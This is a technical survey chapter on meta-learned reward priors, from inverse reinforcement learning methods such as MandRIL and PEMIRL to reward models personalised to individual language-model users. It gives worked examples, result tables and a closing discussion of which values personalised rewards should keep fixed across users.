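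## Reward priors trained for fast adaptation

Fitting a shared prior usually requires first choosing its form, such as a normal distribution, a set of clusters or a basis of $k$ functions. Meta-learning leaves most of that choice to training, and the prior exists only in the weights of a neural network. Gradient-based methods learn starting weights that a few training steps adapt to a new task. Context-based methods keep the weights fixed and give the network an extra input, a short vector called the context variable, which they infer from a demonstration.

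### Learning where to start

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a gradient-based method called MandRIL. It applies model-agnostic meta-learning, a general way to find good starting weights, to IRL. The reward network $r_\theta$ has weights $\theta$ and takes images as input. The training demonstrations come grouped by task, and each round of training has five steps:

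1. Pick a task, take a few of its demonstrations, and hold others back.
2. Compute the policy that the current reward $r_\theta$ implies under the maximum-entropy model, and how often that policy visits each state.
3. Compare these visits with the demonstrator's, and change the weights slightly to lower the reward where the policy goes too often and raise it where the policy goes too seldom.
4. Compute how improbable the held-out demonstrations are under the adapted reward.
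5. Change the original weights $\theta$ so that this held-out loss would have been smaller.

Step 3 is ordinary IRL. With $\mu$ for the policy's visits and $\mu_D$ for the average visits in the demonstrations, the inner gradient and the adapted weights $\phi$ are

$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{tr}}(\theta)=\frac{\partial r_\theta}{\partial\theta}\big(\mathbb E[\mu]-\mu_D\big),\qquad \phi=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L^{\text{tr}}(\theta).$$

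Step 5 needs the derivative of the held-out loss with respect to $\theta$, but that loss depends on $\theta$ only through $\phi$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{test}}(\phi)=(I-\alpha H)\,\nabla_\phi L^{\text{test}}(\phi),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss. It describes how the inner step would have changed if training had started from slightly different weights. Computing it means working out how the policy's visits respond to a change in the reward. (The formula in the paper keeps only the effect of each state's reward on visits to that same state, although a reward in one room also draws visits away from the others.)

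A simpler alternative, which Xu and colleagues call average-gradient pre-training, fits one set of weights to all the training tasks and adapts from there. This can give a very different starting point. Suppose the reward is a single vase weight and the inner step size is 1. Half the homes are full of ornaments and have a true weight of $-8$. Their demonstrations are informative, so the loss has a curvature of 0.8, and one step covers 80% of the distance to the true weight. The other half are nearly empty and have a true weight of $-2$. Their loss has a curvature of 0.2, so one step covers 20% of the distance.

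| Training method | Starting weight | After one step, true weight −8 | After one step, true weight −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | −6.8 | −7.8 | −5.8 |
| MandRIL's objective | −3.2 | −7.0 | −3.0 |

The average-gradient starting point is close to the ornament-filled homes because their data have four times as much influence on it. MandRIL's objective puts the starting point near the empty homes because their demonstrations cannot move the estimate far. The other homes' demonstrations must then correct the estimate. MandRIL's average held-out loss is about 70% lower if the held-out demonstrations agree with the rest.

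The held-out demonstrations must contain the relevant evidence. If both sets of a household's demonstrations come from a room with no vase, neither loss depends on the vase weight, so the household has no influence on the starting weight. If the held-out demonstrations instead come from a room with a vase, the outer loss reflects the whole error in the starting weight, and training can correct it.

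### Early stopping as a prior

If training on the new task ran for long enough, the starting weights would often make little difference. They act as a prior because training stops early. Take one weight and a quadratic loss $\tfrac h2(w-y)^2$, where $y$ is the value that the task's own demonstrations favour. Each step of size $\alpha$ shrinks the distance to $y$ by the factor $1-\alpha h$, so after $k$ steps

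$$w_k=(1-\alpha h)^k\,\theta+\big[1-(1-\alpha h)^k\big]\,y.$$

The first coefficient, like the shrinkage weight $B$, is the share of the estimate that still comes from the starting point. The table uses the earlier household, which has a reading of $-1$ and an error variance of 4, with a starting weight of $-5$ and $\alpha h=0.2$. Its last column gives the between-task variance at which partial pooling would produce the same estimate.

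| Steps | Share left to the start | Estimate | Equivalent between-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −4.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.51 | −3.0 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.11 | −1.4 | 33 |
| 20 | 0.01 | −1.0 | 343 |

So the number of steps has the same effect as the between-task variance. With several weights, the formula applies separately to each direction of curvature. In a direction where the demonstrations provide no gradient, $h$ is zero and the share stays at 1 after any number of steps. This happens in the empty-room example, where the vase weight stays at the value learned from earlier tasks.

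The match with a normal prior is exact when the log-likelihood is quadratic in the weights, as it is for the mean of a normal distribution. Xu and colleagues take this from Grant and colleagues (2018), who showed that for a linear model, a few steps of gradient descent find the most probable weights under a normal prior centred on the starting weights. The covariance of that prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss, so unlike an ordinary prior, it depends on the new task's data.

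The number of demonstrations also affects the two methods differently. Xu and colleagues average the loss over demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations leave $h$, and therefore the share, about the same. Under partial pooling, the same increase lowered $B$ from 0.8 to 0.5. Early stopping would have a similar effect only if the number of steps increased with the number of demonstrations.

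Xu and colleagues call the analogy a coarse approximation for deep networks and say that the adapted weights are unlikely to be the most probable ones under any posterior. A network also uses the same weights for many states, so a training step on demonstrations from an empty hallway could change the reward for breaking a vase, even though the demonstrations contain no evidence about vases. Xu and colleagues trained with one to five inner steps and found that results on new tasks kept improving with up to 20. Since nobody knows $\alpha h$ for each direction of their network, we can't use the table to work out how much of the prior was left after 20 steps.

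### Sprites and houses

The first test was SpriteWorld, a set of navigation tasks that the agent sees as overhead images. Each task uses three pictures of buildings or characters from a computer game. One is the goal and the other two are obstacles, which carry a penalty of 8 to cross, compared with 2 per square for grass and 1 for dirt. Xu and colleagues trained on 1,000 such environments. For each new task, they gave the system demonstrations in one layout, then evaluated its reward in a second layout with the same objects in different places, so memorising the route would not help.

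With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL did much better than all the alternatives. Learning each task from scratch caught up at about 20 demonstrations. Average-gradient pre-training on all tasks did worse than starting from random weights, while pre-training on a single task made little difference. Two networks that took the demonstrations as an extra input, without any gradient steps, fitted the first layout but did badly in the second.

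The second test used simulated houses from the SUNCG dataset. In each of its 1,413 tasks, an agent had to either go to an object or place, or pick something up and take it to another room. The reward network received first-person views with each pixel labeled by object type. Xu and colleagues trained on 1,004 tasks and gave the system five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows success rates, averaged over three runs.

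| Method | Known houses, pick and place | Known houses, navigation | New houses, pick and place | New houses, navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Average-gradient pre-training | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |

Average-gradient pre-training led to negative transfer, meaning the system did worse with data from other tasks than without it. MandRIL used the same earlier tasks and did better than learning from scratch, so the harm came from how pre-training used the data. One possible reason, suggested by the vase example, is that weights that fit all the tasks on average are hard to adapt to any single task in a few steps.

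MandRIL gained about ten percentage points on pick-and-place tasks in known houses, but less than three on navigation, where learning from scratch already worked well. The from-scratch method had only five demonstrations, but IRL also computes what the agent could have done elsewhere in the house, so the method trained on about 2,258 images per house.

MandRIL's starting weights, unlike the mean of a normal prior, are not a usable guess for a task without demonstrations. A robot that acted on them would fail at nearly every pick-and-place task, as the last row of the table shows.

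### When the transition probabilities are unknown

MandRIL has to compute the policy and how often it visits each state repeatedly, which requires a small world with known transition probabilities. Gleave and Habryka tried to remove this requirement in 2018, at about the same time as the first version of MandRIL. Their method, meta-AIRL, learns starting weights for adversarial IRL, which trains a policy against a discriminator and which Glazer and colleagues also used. The policy acts in a simulator, so the method doesn't need known transition probabilities.

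To save computation they used Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm without second derivatives. It picks a task, runs $N$ steps of adversarial IRL from the current start $\phi$ to reach weights $\theta_N$, and then moves the start part of the way there:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\alpha(\theta_N-\phi).$$

With one step ($N=1$), this is just average-gradient training. With two or more, it approximates a simplified version of the algorithm behind MandRIL. Adversarial IRL also needs a policy for each task, and the experiments covered both restarting the policy from random weights each time and keeping a separate policy for every task.

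The Meta-AIRL experiments used mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. This version had a hill and a flag on each side. Reaching the goal flag earned 100 points, and touching the other flag lost 100. In the first experiment, the goal was always on the left in one task and always on the right in the other. Meta-AIRL solved both tasks, but ordinary adversarial IRL also solved them with only a handful of trajectories, so a prior had little room to help.

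In the second experiment, the goal was the red flag in one task and the blue flag in the other, and the flags switched sides at random between episodes. Ordinary adversarial IRL could not reliably solve even one of these tasks with 100 trajectories, and meta-AIRL failed too. Reptile learns from the result of the inner training, so it cannot find a good starting point if the inner training makes no progress. Gleave and Habryka blamed the expert's bimodal behaviour, since the best route goes left in some episodes and right in others. They suspected a problem related to mode collapse, a fault of adversarial training in which a generator produces only some of the patterns in its data.

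They also found that a learned reward often failed to train a new policy, even when the policy trained alongside it did well. Glazer and colleagues later had the same problem with common-sense rewards. The mountain-car experiments are therefore weak evidence about the value of shared starting weights, because the underlying single-task method either worked well without them or did not work.

### Inferring a context variable

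Both of these methods need demonstrations sorted by task. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, removed this requirement with PEMIRL. They assume that each demonstration has a hidden context $m$, such as the position of a goal, and that one reward function $f(s,a,m)$ covers every task. Training involves three networks:

1. An inference network reads a demonstration $\tau$ and returns a distribution $q(m\mid\tau)$, from which the program draws one $m$.
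2. A policy network receives $m$ and acts in the simulator.
3. A reward network receives the same $m$ and learns to give the expert's steps more reward than the policy's, as in other adversarial methods.

For a new task, the system infers the context $m$ from a single demonstration and trains a new policy on $f(s,a,m)$, keeping the reward network's weights fixed. The shared prior consists of the distribution of contexts across the training demonstrations and the reward the network assigns to each context. One can sample from this prior by picking a training demonstration at random and inferring its $m$.

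Adding $m$ as an input is not enough, because training might produce a reward network that gives it no weight and fits a single compromise reward to everything. Yu and colleagues therefore add a term based on mutual information, which measures how much a trajectory reduces uncertainty about its context:

$$L_{\text{info}}=\mathbb E_{m,\;\tau\sim p_f(\tau\mid m)}\big[\log q(m\mid\tau)\big].$$

Here $p_f(\tau\mid m)$ is the distribution of trajectories that the learned reward produces for context $m$. The term is large when the inference network can recover $m$ from those trajectories. Suppose half the demonstrations go to a goal on the left and half to one on the right, with one context for each goal. If the reward ignores $m$, both contexts produce the same trajectories, so the network can do no better than give each context a probability of 0.5, and the term is $\log 0.5\approx-0.69$. If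 each context leads to its own goal, the term rises to 0. The ordinary IRL objective still applies, so the trajectories must also resemble the demonstrations.

The term favours any difference that persists through a trajectory, and the unlabelled data doesn't show which differences reflect goals. If some demonstrators drive fast out of habit, $m$ could encode speed, and the learned reward would then represent the habit as a goal.

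Yu and colleagues also split the reward into two parts:

$$f=r(s,m)+\gamma h(s',m)-h(s,m),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Along a trajectory, the discounted $h$ terms cancel except at the two ends, so for a fixed starting state and a long enough trajectory they barely affect which policy is best. During training they can absorb hints that work only in the original environment, so that $r$ is more likely to describe the goal itself.

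### Changing the environment after the demonstration

The first experiments varied the task but kept the environment fixed. A point had to get round a barrier in a maze to reach a goal, a four-legged "ant" had to walk forwards or backwards, and two robot arms had to move objects to target positions. Given one demonstration, PEMIRL's policy did about as well as imitation methods with a context variable, so inferring a reward brought no clear advantage. Adversarial IRL without a context variable did much worse, scoring $-18.15$ in the maze, compared with $-7.37$ for PEMIRL and $-5.21$ for the expert.

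The reward became useful when Yu and colleagues changed the environment after the demonstration. In one test, they moved the barrier to the other side of the maze. In the other, they shortened and disabled two of the ant's legs, so it had to find a new way to walk. The table gives average returns under the true reward.

| Agent | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |
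| Imitation with a context variable | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| PEMIRL's original policy | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| New policy, reward without a context variable | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy, PEMIRL's reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |

Only the last agent had both the right goal and a chance to practise in the new environment. It came close to the expert in the maze but got less than half the expert's return with the ant. The ant result is also weak evidence of how the system handles new tasks, because that domain had only two tasks, forwards and backwards, so the system only had to recognise a direction from training. The maze, by contrast, had 100 training tasks and 30 others for testing.

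In an ablation on the moved barrier, removing the mutual-information term lowered the return from $-14.13$ to $-39.24$. The return with the term was still worse than the $-9.04$ in the main experiment, which suggests that results vary between sets of runs by more than the reported spread of about 1. Giving $m$ one, three or five dimensions produced returns between $-15.41$ and $-10.58$, all well above those of the imitation methods.

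PEMIRL adapts quickly in that it needs only one demonstration, but training the new policy still took 5.4 million simulated steps in the maze and 18 million with the ant, slightly more than training with the true reward took. That much training would hardly be practical on a real robot, so the method depends on having a simulator of the new environment.

### From single agents to taxi fleets

Later work extended the context variable to harder settings. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combined it with options, which are reusable skills that last for several steps. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied it to large populations. In a mean field game, each agent responds to the overall distribution of agents rather than to each agent individually. For example,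 a taxi driver needs to know how many empty taxis are in each district, but not where each one is.

The distribution of agents now depends on the context, but the trajectories are unlabelled. Chen and colleagues therefore also use the inference network to estimate the distribution for each context, by counting visits to each state and weighting every trajectory by $q(m\mid\tau)$. They add the same mutual-information term as PEMIRL to make the reward depend on $m$.

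In simulations of a virus, the spread of malware, and firms' investment in quality, the learned policies stayed close to the experts'. The two comparison methods deviated much more. Neither had a context variable, so the experiment supports using one but not this particular way of learning it.

Chen and colleagues also fitted the model to a month of taxi records from part of Queens in New York, with two contexts for drivers' preferences. In one setting, the resulting policy raised average profit by 2.8%, or about 13 cents per ride, while serving 0.4% fewer passengers. They calculated profits for both the new and old policies with their own context-dependent profit model, so the gain could be wrong if that model is wrong about what drivers earn.

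### The cost of preparing for tasks that never come

Meta-training takes a lot of resources, which makes sense only if many new tasks will follow. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked at the opposite case, in which a robot has to learn one new task from a few demonstrations. They reran PEMIRL on nine simulated tasks, including a maze, block stacking and opening a door.

| Method | Average success |
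|---|---|
| PEMIRL | 11.0% |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | 35.9% |
| Copying actions, conditioned on a demonstration | 40.7% |
| Liu and Zhang's method | 81.2% |

Liu and Zhang attribute PEMIRL's result to meta-training using up much of a fixed budget. A mismatch in assumptions may also have contributed, since PEMIRL assumes that all tasks share the same transition probabilities, and seven of the nine tasks each had their own. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because PEMIRL also succeeded on only 0.7% of attempts at block stacking, where Liu and Zhang report no difference in transition probabilities. Liu and Zhang were comparing PEMIRL with their own method, which did best, in a situation that PEMIRL was not designed for. The comparison still shows that meta-learning can be a poor choice when there is only one new task.

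One alternative also shares part of the reward across tasks, but needs only demonstrations from the other tasks, not simulators for them. One network takes a demonstration and a single step, and estimates whether the step came from an expert at the same task. A second function, learned from the new task alone, estimates how far the agent has strayed from expert behaviour and rewards it for returning. In block stacking, performance improved when the shared dataset grew from two tasks to four, but hardly changed between four and eight.

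### Known dynamics, uncertainty and unfamiliar tasks

The three main methods differ in what they require and in how a new task can change the reward.

| | MandRIL | Meta-AIRL | PEMIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the prior | Starting weights | Starting weights | Contexts and a shared reward network |
| Transition probabilities | Must be known | Simulator is enough | Simulator is enough |
| Demonstrations sorted by task | Yes | Yes | No |
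| Uncertainty about the reward | None | None | Distribution over contexts |
| Effect of new demonstrations | Can change every weight | Can change every weight | Change only the context |

MandRIL and meta-AIRL each return a single reward without a measure of confidence. After adaptation, the system can't determine whether a vase weight came from the household's behaviour or was left over from the starting weights. Xu and colleagues mention more fully probabilistic versions as future work.

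PEMIRL represents some uncertainty through a distribution over contexts. Its inference is modelled on that of PEARL, a reinforcement learning method. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PEARL's context variable as a belief about the current task. A demonstration in an empty room should ideally produce a wide distribution over contexts, but PEMIRL draws one context and trains a policy on the reward for that context alone. Averaging the reward over many draws would be closer to the posterior mean that Ramachandran and Amir showed to be best. PEMIRL also doesn't represent uncertainty about the reward network that maps contexts to rewards.

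The shape of the distribution also matters. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PEARL's single normal prior over contexts tends to blend distinct kinds of task into one smooth representation. A normal prior for homes with porcelain and plastic vases has the same problem. PEMIRL avoids imposing a normal shape by drawing its contexts from real demonstrations.

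Gradient-based methods can adapt further to tasks outside the training set. With enough steps, the starting point stops affecting the learned reward wherever the demonstrations provide a gradient, so MandRIL can in principle learn a reward unlike any it trained on. PEMIRL can only choose among the rewards its fixed network produces, however many demonstrations it receives, just as a frozen basis limits a new task to combinations of old functions.

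*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) infers rewards for new combinations of familiar goals and environments by learning separate representations for the goal and for how the environment responds to actions. After training on a cheetah robot running forwards on a normal surface and backwards on a slippery one, it can produce a reward for running forwards on a slippery surface. It achieved the highest returns of the methods compared on four simulated control benchmarks. It needs labels for the goal, the environment and the stage of the task, as well as a few expert states from the new combination. The theory offers no guarantee unless both the goal and the environment appeared in training.

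*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies policies rather than inferred rewards, notes that anticipating every objective remains difficult even as simulated environments become easier to generate. Published tests of reward priors mostly avoid this problem. Xu and colleagues tested MandRIL on pictures it had never seen, and it still beat the alternatives, but the costs of obstacles, grass and dirt were the same as in training. Yu and colleagues moved the barrier and disabled the ant's legs, but the goals remained of a familiar kind. A harder test would use a demonstrator who preferred grass to dirt, because the system would have to unlearn something that had been true in every earlier task.

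## Reward models shared across users of language models

People disagree about which of a language model's possible answers to a question is best. One user wants a full explanation, while another wants two lines. Developers usually learn such preferences by showing people two answers to the same prompt, asking which is better, and fitting a reward model, a learned function that scores answers, to these comparisons. Here each user is a task. A new user supplies only a handful of comparisons, so most of the information has to come from other users.

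### Learning from comparisons

The usual likelihood for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$, it gives the probability that a user prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If a long answer scores 2 and a short one scores 1, the exponential choice rule gives a 73% chance that the user picks the long one. With a gap of 3 instead of 1, the chance rises to 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so politeness has no effect if the two answers are always equally polite, just as the vase weight had no effect in the empty room.

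Fitting one reward to all users is complete pooling. Suppose 60% of users always prefer the long answer and 40% always prefer the short one. The best single fit gives the long answer a reward lead $d$ with $\sigma(d)=0.6$, so $d$ is about 0.4. A language model that maximises this reward writes long answers for everyone, including the 40% who prefer short ones. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, found the same problem in simulated control tasks. A single reward averaged the users' different goals, and when one group was larger, it reflected only the larger group's goals.

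### Describing the user to a shared model

Their remedy, variational preference learning, is close to PEMIRL, but it infers the context variable, here called $z$, from a few of a user's labelled comparisons instead of a demonstration. The encoder network returns a normal distribution $q(z)$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(\text{choice}\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

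The first term is high when $z$ helps to predict the user's other choices. The second penalises differences between $q$ and a common prior $p(z)$, so $q$ should stay near the prior when a user's comparisons are uninformative.

Poddar and colleagues designed their method for a new user who answers two to eight survey questions. They tested it on simulated users who cared only about helpfulness or only about honesty. A single reward for all users predicted 49.8% of choices, while their method predicted 74.8%. With four types of user, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. They had removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, so a single reward had little chance of doing well. The experiment shows that the encoder can often identify which of a few known types a user belongs to.

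Few-shot conditioning puts the user's past choices directly into the prompt instead of encoding them in a separate vector. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a language model on over a million preferences from simulated users. In each training example, the model sees some of one user's choices and learns to predict another choice by the same user. The shared prior is therefore in the network's weights. In a task about film reviews, a new user supplied four or eight choices. Eight choices between two answers can distinguish at most $2^8=256$ kinds of user, however good the model is.

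In a study with 50 people and 11 questions, participants preferred the personalised answers to the base model's 68% of the time, and to those from a model fine-tuned without personalisation 72% of the time.

Later work casts doubt on what such models learn from past choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a user's history, so that it described someone with the opposite tastes. Among predictions that had been correct before the swap, 86% stayed the same. The models did use the history, which raised one model's training accuracy on the helpfulness-or-honesty data from 48% to 97%. So they must have been getting much of their information from something other than which answer the user preferred. They may have relied on the topics of earlier questions, in which case such a model could fail for a user who asks about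 familiar topics but has unfamiliar tastes.

Wang and colleagues therefore let each comparison change a small set of weights $W$, starting from values that all users share:

$$W\leftarrow W+\eta\,v\,(k^+-k^-)^{\top}.$$

Here $k^+$ and $k^-$ represent the chosen and rejected answers, $v$ is a learned direction associated with higher reward, and $\eta$ is a step size. Swapping the labels now exactly reverses the update. The method improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over earlier methods. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) reports a failure in a related setting, where the language model stays frozen and only the prompt adapts. It links the failure to the same kind of shortcut.

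### Weights on shared reward functions

A reward basis describes each user with a few explicit numbers. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) learn the basis functions from the first group of users and then freeze them, so a new user needs only a set of non-negative weights that add up to one. They reported 71.0% accuracy with about four comparisons from each new user in PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and language models, against 61.0% for a single reward.

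They also tested the method on simulated users with nine comparisons each. In the most diverse setting, its accuracy was 93%, compared with 86% for a single reward. But each simulated user's preferences came from a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which is the structure the method assumes.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, allow negative weights and choose which questions to ask each user. After each reply, their system looks for the two answers between which the user's preference is most uncertain, given its current estimate of the user's weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. A new user typically answers 10 to 20.

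To test the method on people, they learned the basis from simulated users and recruited 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons for the system to learn from and 15 more to test it. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%.

These methods share the basis but make little use of how its weights vary across users. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights, which amounts to a normal prior centred on zero rather than on a typical user's weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises both methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and giving only point estimates, with no measure of uncertainty.

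### Meta Reward Modeling

Another way to use data from many users is to learn a shared starting point for adapting to each one. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with a method they call Meta Reward Modeling. Like LoRe, it scores answers with a weighted sum of $K$ base functions. All users share these functions and a set of starting weights $w_0$, and only the weights $w_i$ adapt to each user. The main experiments use $K=2$, so each user has two weights. The base functions take as input an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a prompt and an answer, from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward.

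Training has the same two loops as MandRIL, except that MandRIL adapts the whole reward network to each task. The inner loop takes one gradient step from $w_0$ on a tenth of a user's comparisons to get $w_i$. The outer loop changes both $w_0$ and the base functions to improve predictions on the rest, called the query set. For a single comparison, let $\Delta$ list the chosen answer's base scores minus the rejected answer's, and let $p$ be the probability the model gave to the user's actual choice. The inner step is then

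$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

Suppose one base function measures detail, the other measures plain language, and both start with a weight of 0.5. The user chooses an answer that scores 1 lower on detail and 2 higher on plain language. The reward gap is 0.5, so the model's probability for this choice is $p=0.62$. With $\alpha=1$, the weights become 0.12 and 1.26, and the probability of the same choice rises to 0.92.

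The steps in the experiments were probably much smaller. Cai and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. Such a small change can reverse a prediction only if the two answers nearly tie or the base scores are very large. Accuracy for new users rose when they supplied more comparisons, so adaptation had some effect, but much of the method's accuracy may come from the shared part.

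#### Users who are hard to fit

If training minimises the average loss, it can neglect a few users with unusual tastes. The outer loop therefore multiplies each user's query loss $L_i$ by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i-\tau}{\gamma}\right).$$

The threshold $\tau$ separates the hardest users in a batch from the rest, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. In the main experiments, each batch has two users, half of them count as hard, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If their losses are 0.4 and 0.9, with the threshold halfway between, the weights are 0.38 and 0.62, so each unit of the harder user's loss counts about 1.6 times as much. Discarding the easier users worked less well.

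A high loss can mean that a user has unusual but consistent preferences or that they clicked at random, and the formula gives the user extra weight in either case.

#### Results on real comparisons

Cai and colleagues used two datasets. PRISM had 1,287 users after filtering, with about six conversations each. Reddit TLDR had 40 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts, with about 3,750 comparisons each. The researchers trained on half the users. For each of the others, they used part of the data for adaptation (50 comparisons in TLDR) and the rest for testing. The table gives accuracy for these new users, averaged over 20 random splits. The TLDR columns differ in how many comparisons each training user supplied.

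| Method | PRISM | TLDR, 100 | TLDR, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Written profile of each user | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

The fairest comparison is with the fifth row, because most of the baselines used the older embeddings too. There, Meta Reward Modeling made small gains, beating a single reward by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points and the best alternative by 0.4 to 0.7. On PRISM, two of the three other personalised methods in the table did worse than no personalisation.

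The result for LoRe also differs from the 71.0% that Bose and colleagues reported on PRISM. The two teams filtered and split the data in similar ways, and their descriptions don't clearly explain the eight-point gap. Until someone explains it, differences of half a point between methods mean little.

Cai and colleagues then removed one component at a time on PRISM. Training each user's weights independently lowered accuracy on new users from 64.9% to 63.1%, which matched LoRe's accuracy. Replacing the basis with a single adaptable network gave 63.8%, and removing the extra weight on hard users gave 64.5%. Using more than two base functions did not help. Shenfeld and colleagues found gains up to about six functions on PRISM, but with judgments generated by a language model.

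The treatment of hard users raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users, the group it was meant to help, only from 37.2% to 37.9%. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, but this doesn't by itself show that the model had those users' tastes backwards. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37% by chance.

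The methods differ in where they keep the shared prior and in how much they ask of a new user.

| Method | Shared prior | What adapts | Comparisons from a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning | Distribution over hidden vectors, and a reward network | The hidden vector | 2–8 |
| FSPO | Weights of a language model | Only the prompt | 4 or 8 for film reviews |
| LoRe | Basis functions | Weights that sum to one | About 4, 9 or 50 |
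| Reward factorisation | Basis functions, and a penalty on large weights | Unrestricted weights | 10–20, chosen by the system |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Basis functions and starting weights | Two weights | Part of a few conversations, or 50 |

### Simulated users, minorities and newcomers

The largest gains come from tests with simulated users. On general questions, FSPO's answers won 82.6% of comparisons with the base model when a language model played the users, but 68% when real people judged. Shenfeld and colleagues' method won 80% after ten answers from simulated PRISM users and 67% after 15 from volunteers. The human tests also differed in other ways, so the drop doesn't measure only the difference between simulated and real people.

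Simulated users are probably easier to model than real people because researchers make them consistent. Singh and colleagues added details to vague user descriptions until a language model could label preferences reliably, and generated new data if users disagreed too much. Shenfeld and colleagues built their simulated population from seven attributes, such as length. Real people may differ in ways that nobody thought to simulate. Real data are also hard to use because few datasets record several people's opinions of the same two answers.

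*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that current reward models fall far short of near-perfect accuracy on personal preferences, and reports that greater model capacity does not reliably close the gap. *PerSPL* (2026) tries to ease the shortage of comparisons by also training on unpaired data.

Average accuracy can hide poor results for minorities. If 90% of users share a taste and 10% have the opposite one, a single reward can score 90% overall and 0% for the minority. A small set of base reward functions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose 2% of users care mainly about whether an answer cites its sources. With only two base functions, training will usually lower the total loss more by using both for tastes that divide many users than by using one for citations. Bose and colleagues add that language models used as judges tend to underweight minority preferences, so a test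 with such a judge may miss these poor results.

The new users in these tests are also not very different from the training users. PRISM includes people from 75 countries, but the split is random, so training and test users come from the same population. The two human studies went further by moving from simulated users to real ones, though mostly on questions of style and everyday advice. Singh and colleagues also tested simulated film reviewers who were between the types used in training. With four past choices, the win rate fell from 78.4% to 71.3%. Users outside the range of training types would be a harder test.

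As with any frozen basis, more comparisons may not help such a user. LoRe is even more restrictive because its weights can't be negative. If no base function favours informal answers, LoRe can at best ignore formality for someone who dislikes it.

### Values that should not vary by user

Cai and colleagues argue that personal rewards should respect shared safety limits and social norms, but say their method doesn't enforce any. Singh and colleagues left political and other value-based preferences out of their main experiments and used topics such as travel instead. They were concerned that adaptation could create echo chambers or amplify harmful views.

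Comparisons don't show whether a preference reflects taste or error. If someone believes a false medical claim and prefers answers that confirm it, the Bradley-Terry model treats this just like a preference for short answers. Giving extra weight to users whose preferences are hard to fit could make this problem worse. A person who consistently prefers dangerous instructions is hard to fit, so the extra weight would give that person more influence on the functions all users share.

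One solution is to add a fixed reward component that no user's comparisons can change. But a large enough personal reward can still outweigh it, as with the learned penalties for breaking traffic rules. Cai and colleagues also suggest a separate safety model that filters out unacceptable answers, which avoids that trade-off.

Someone still has to decide what the fixed part contains. Poddar and colleagues object that current systems already rely on values chosen by a small group of AI researchers, and that a single standard can ignore minorities. This objection becomes stronger as developers fix more values. Measuring how much users differ can't determine which values to fix. Wide disagreement about vaccines isn't a reason to give people different facts, and a model shouldn't ignore someone's religious diet just because most users agree about what to eat.

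A reasonable starting point is to adapt tone, length and level of detail to each user, while keeping factual accuracy and limits on serious harm the same for everyone. Many preferences fall between these groups. For example, a patient may want a gentle account of a diagnosis, and it is hard to say when leaving out bad news stops being a matter of tone and becomes a matter of accuracy.

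## How errors pass through a shared prior

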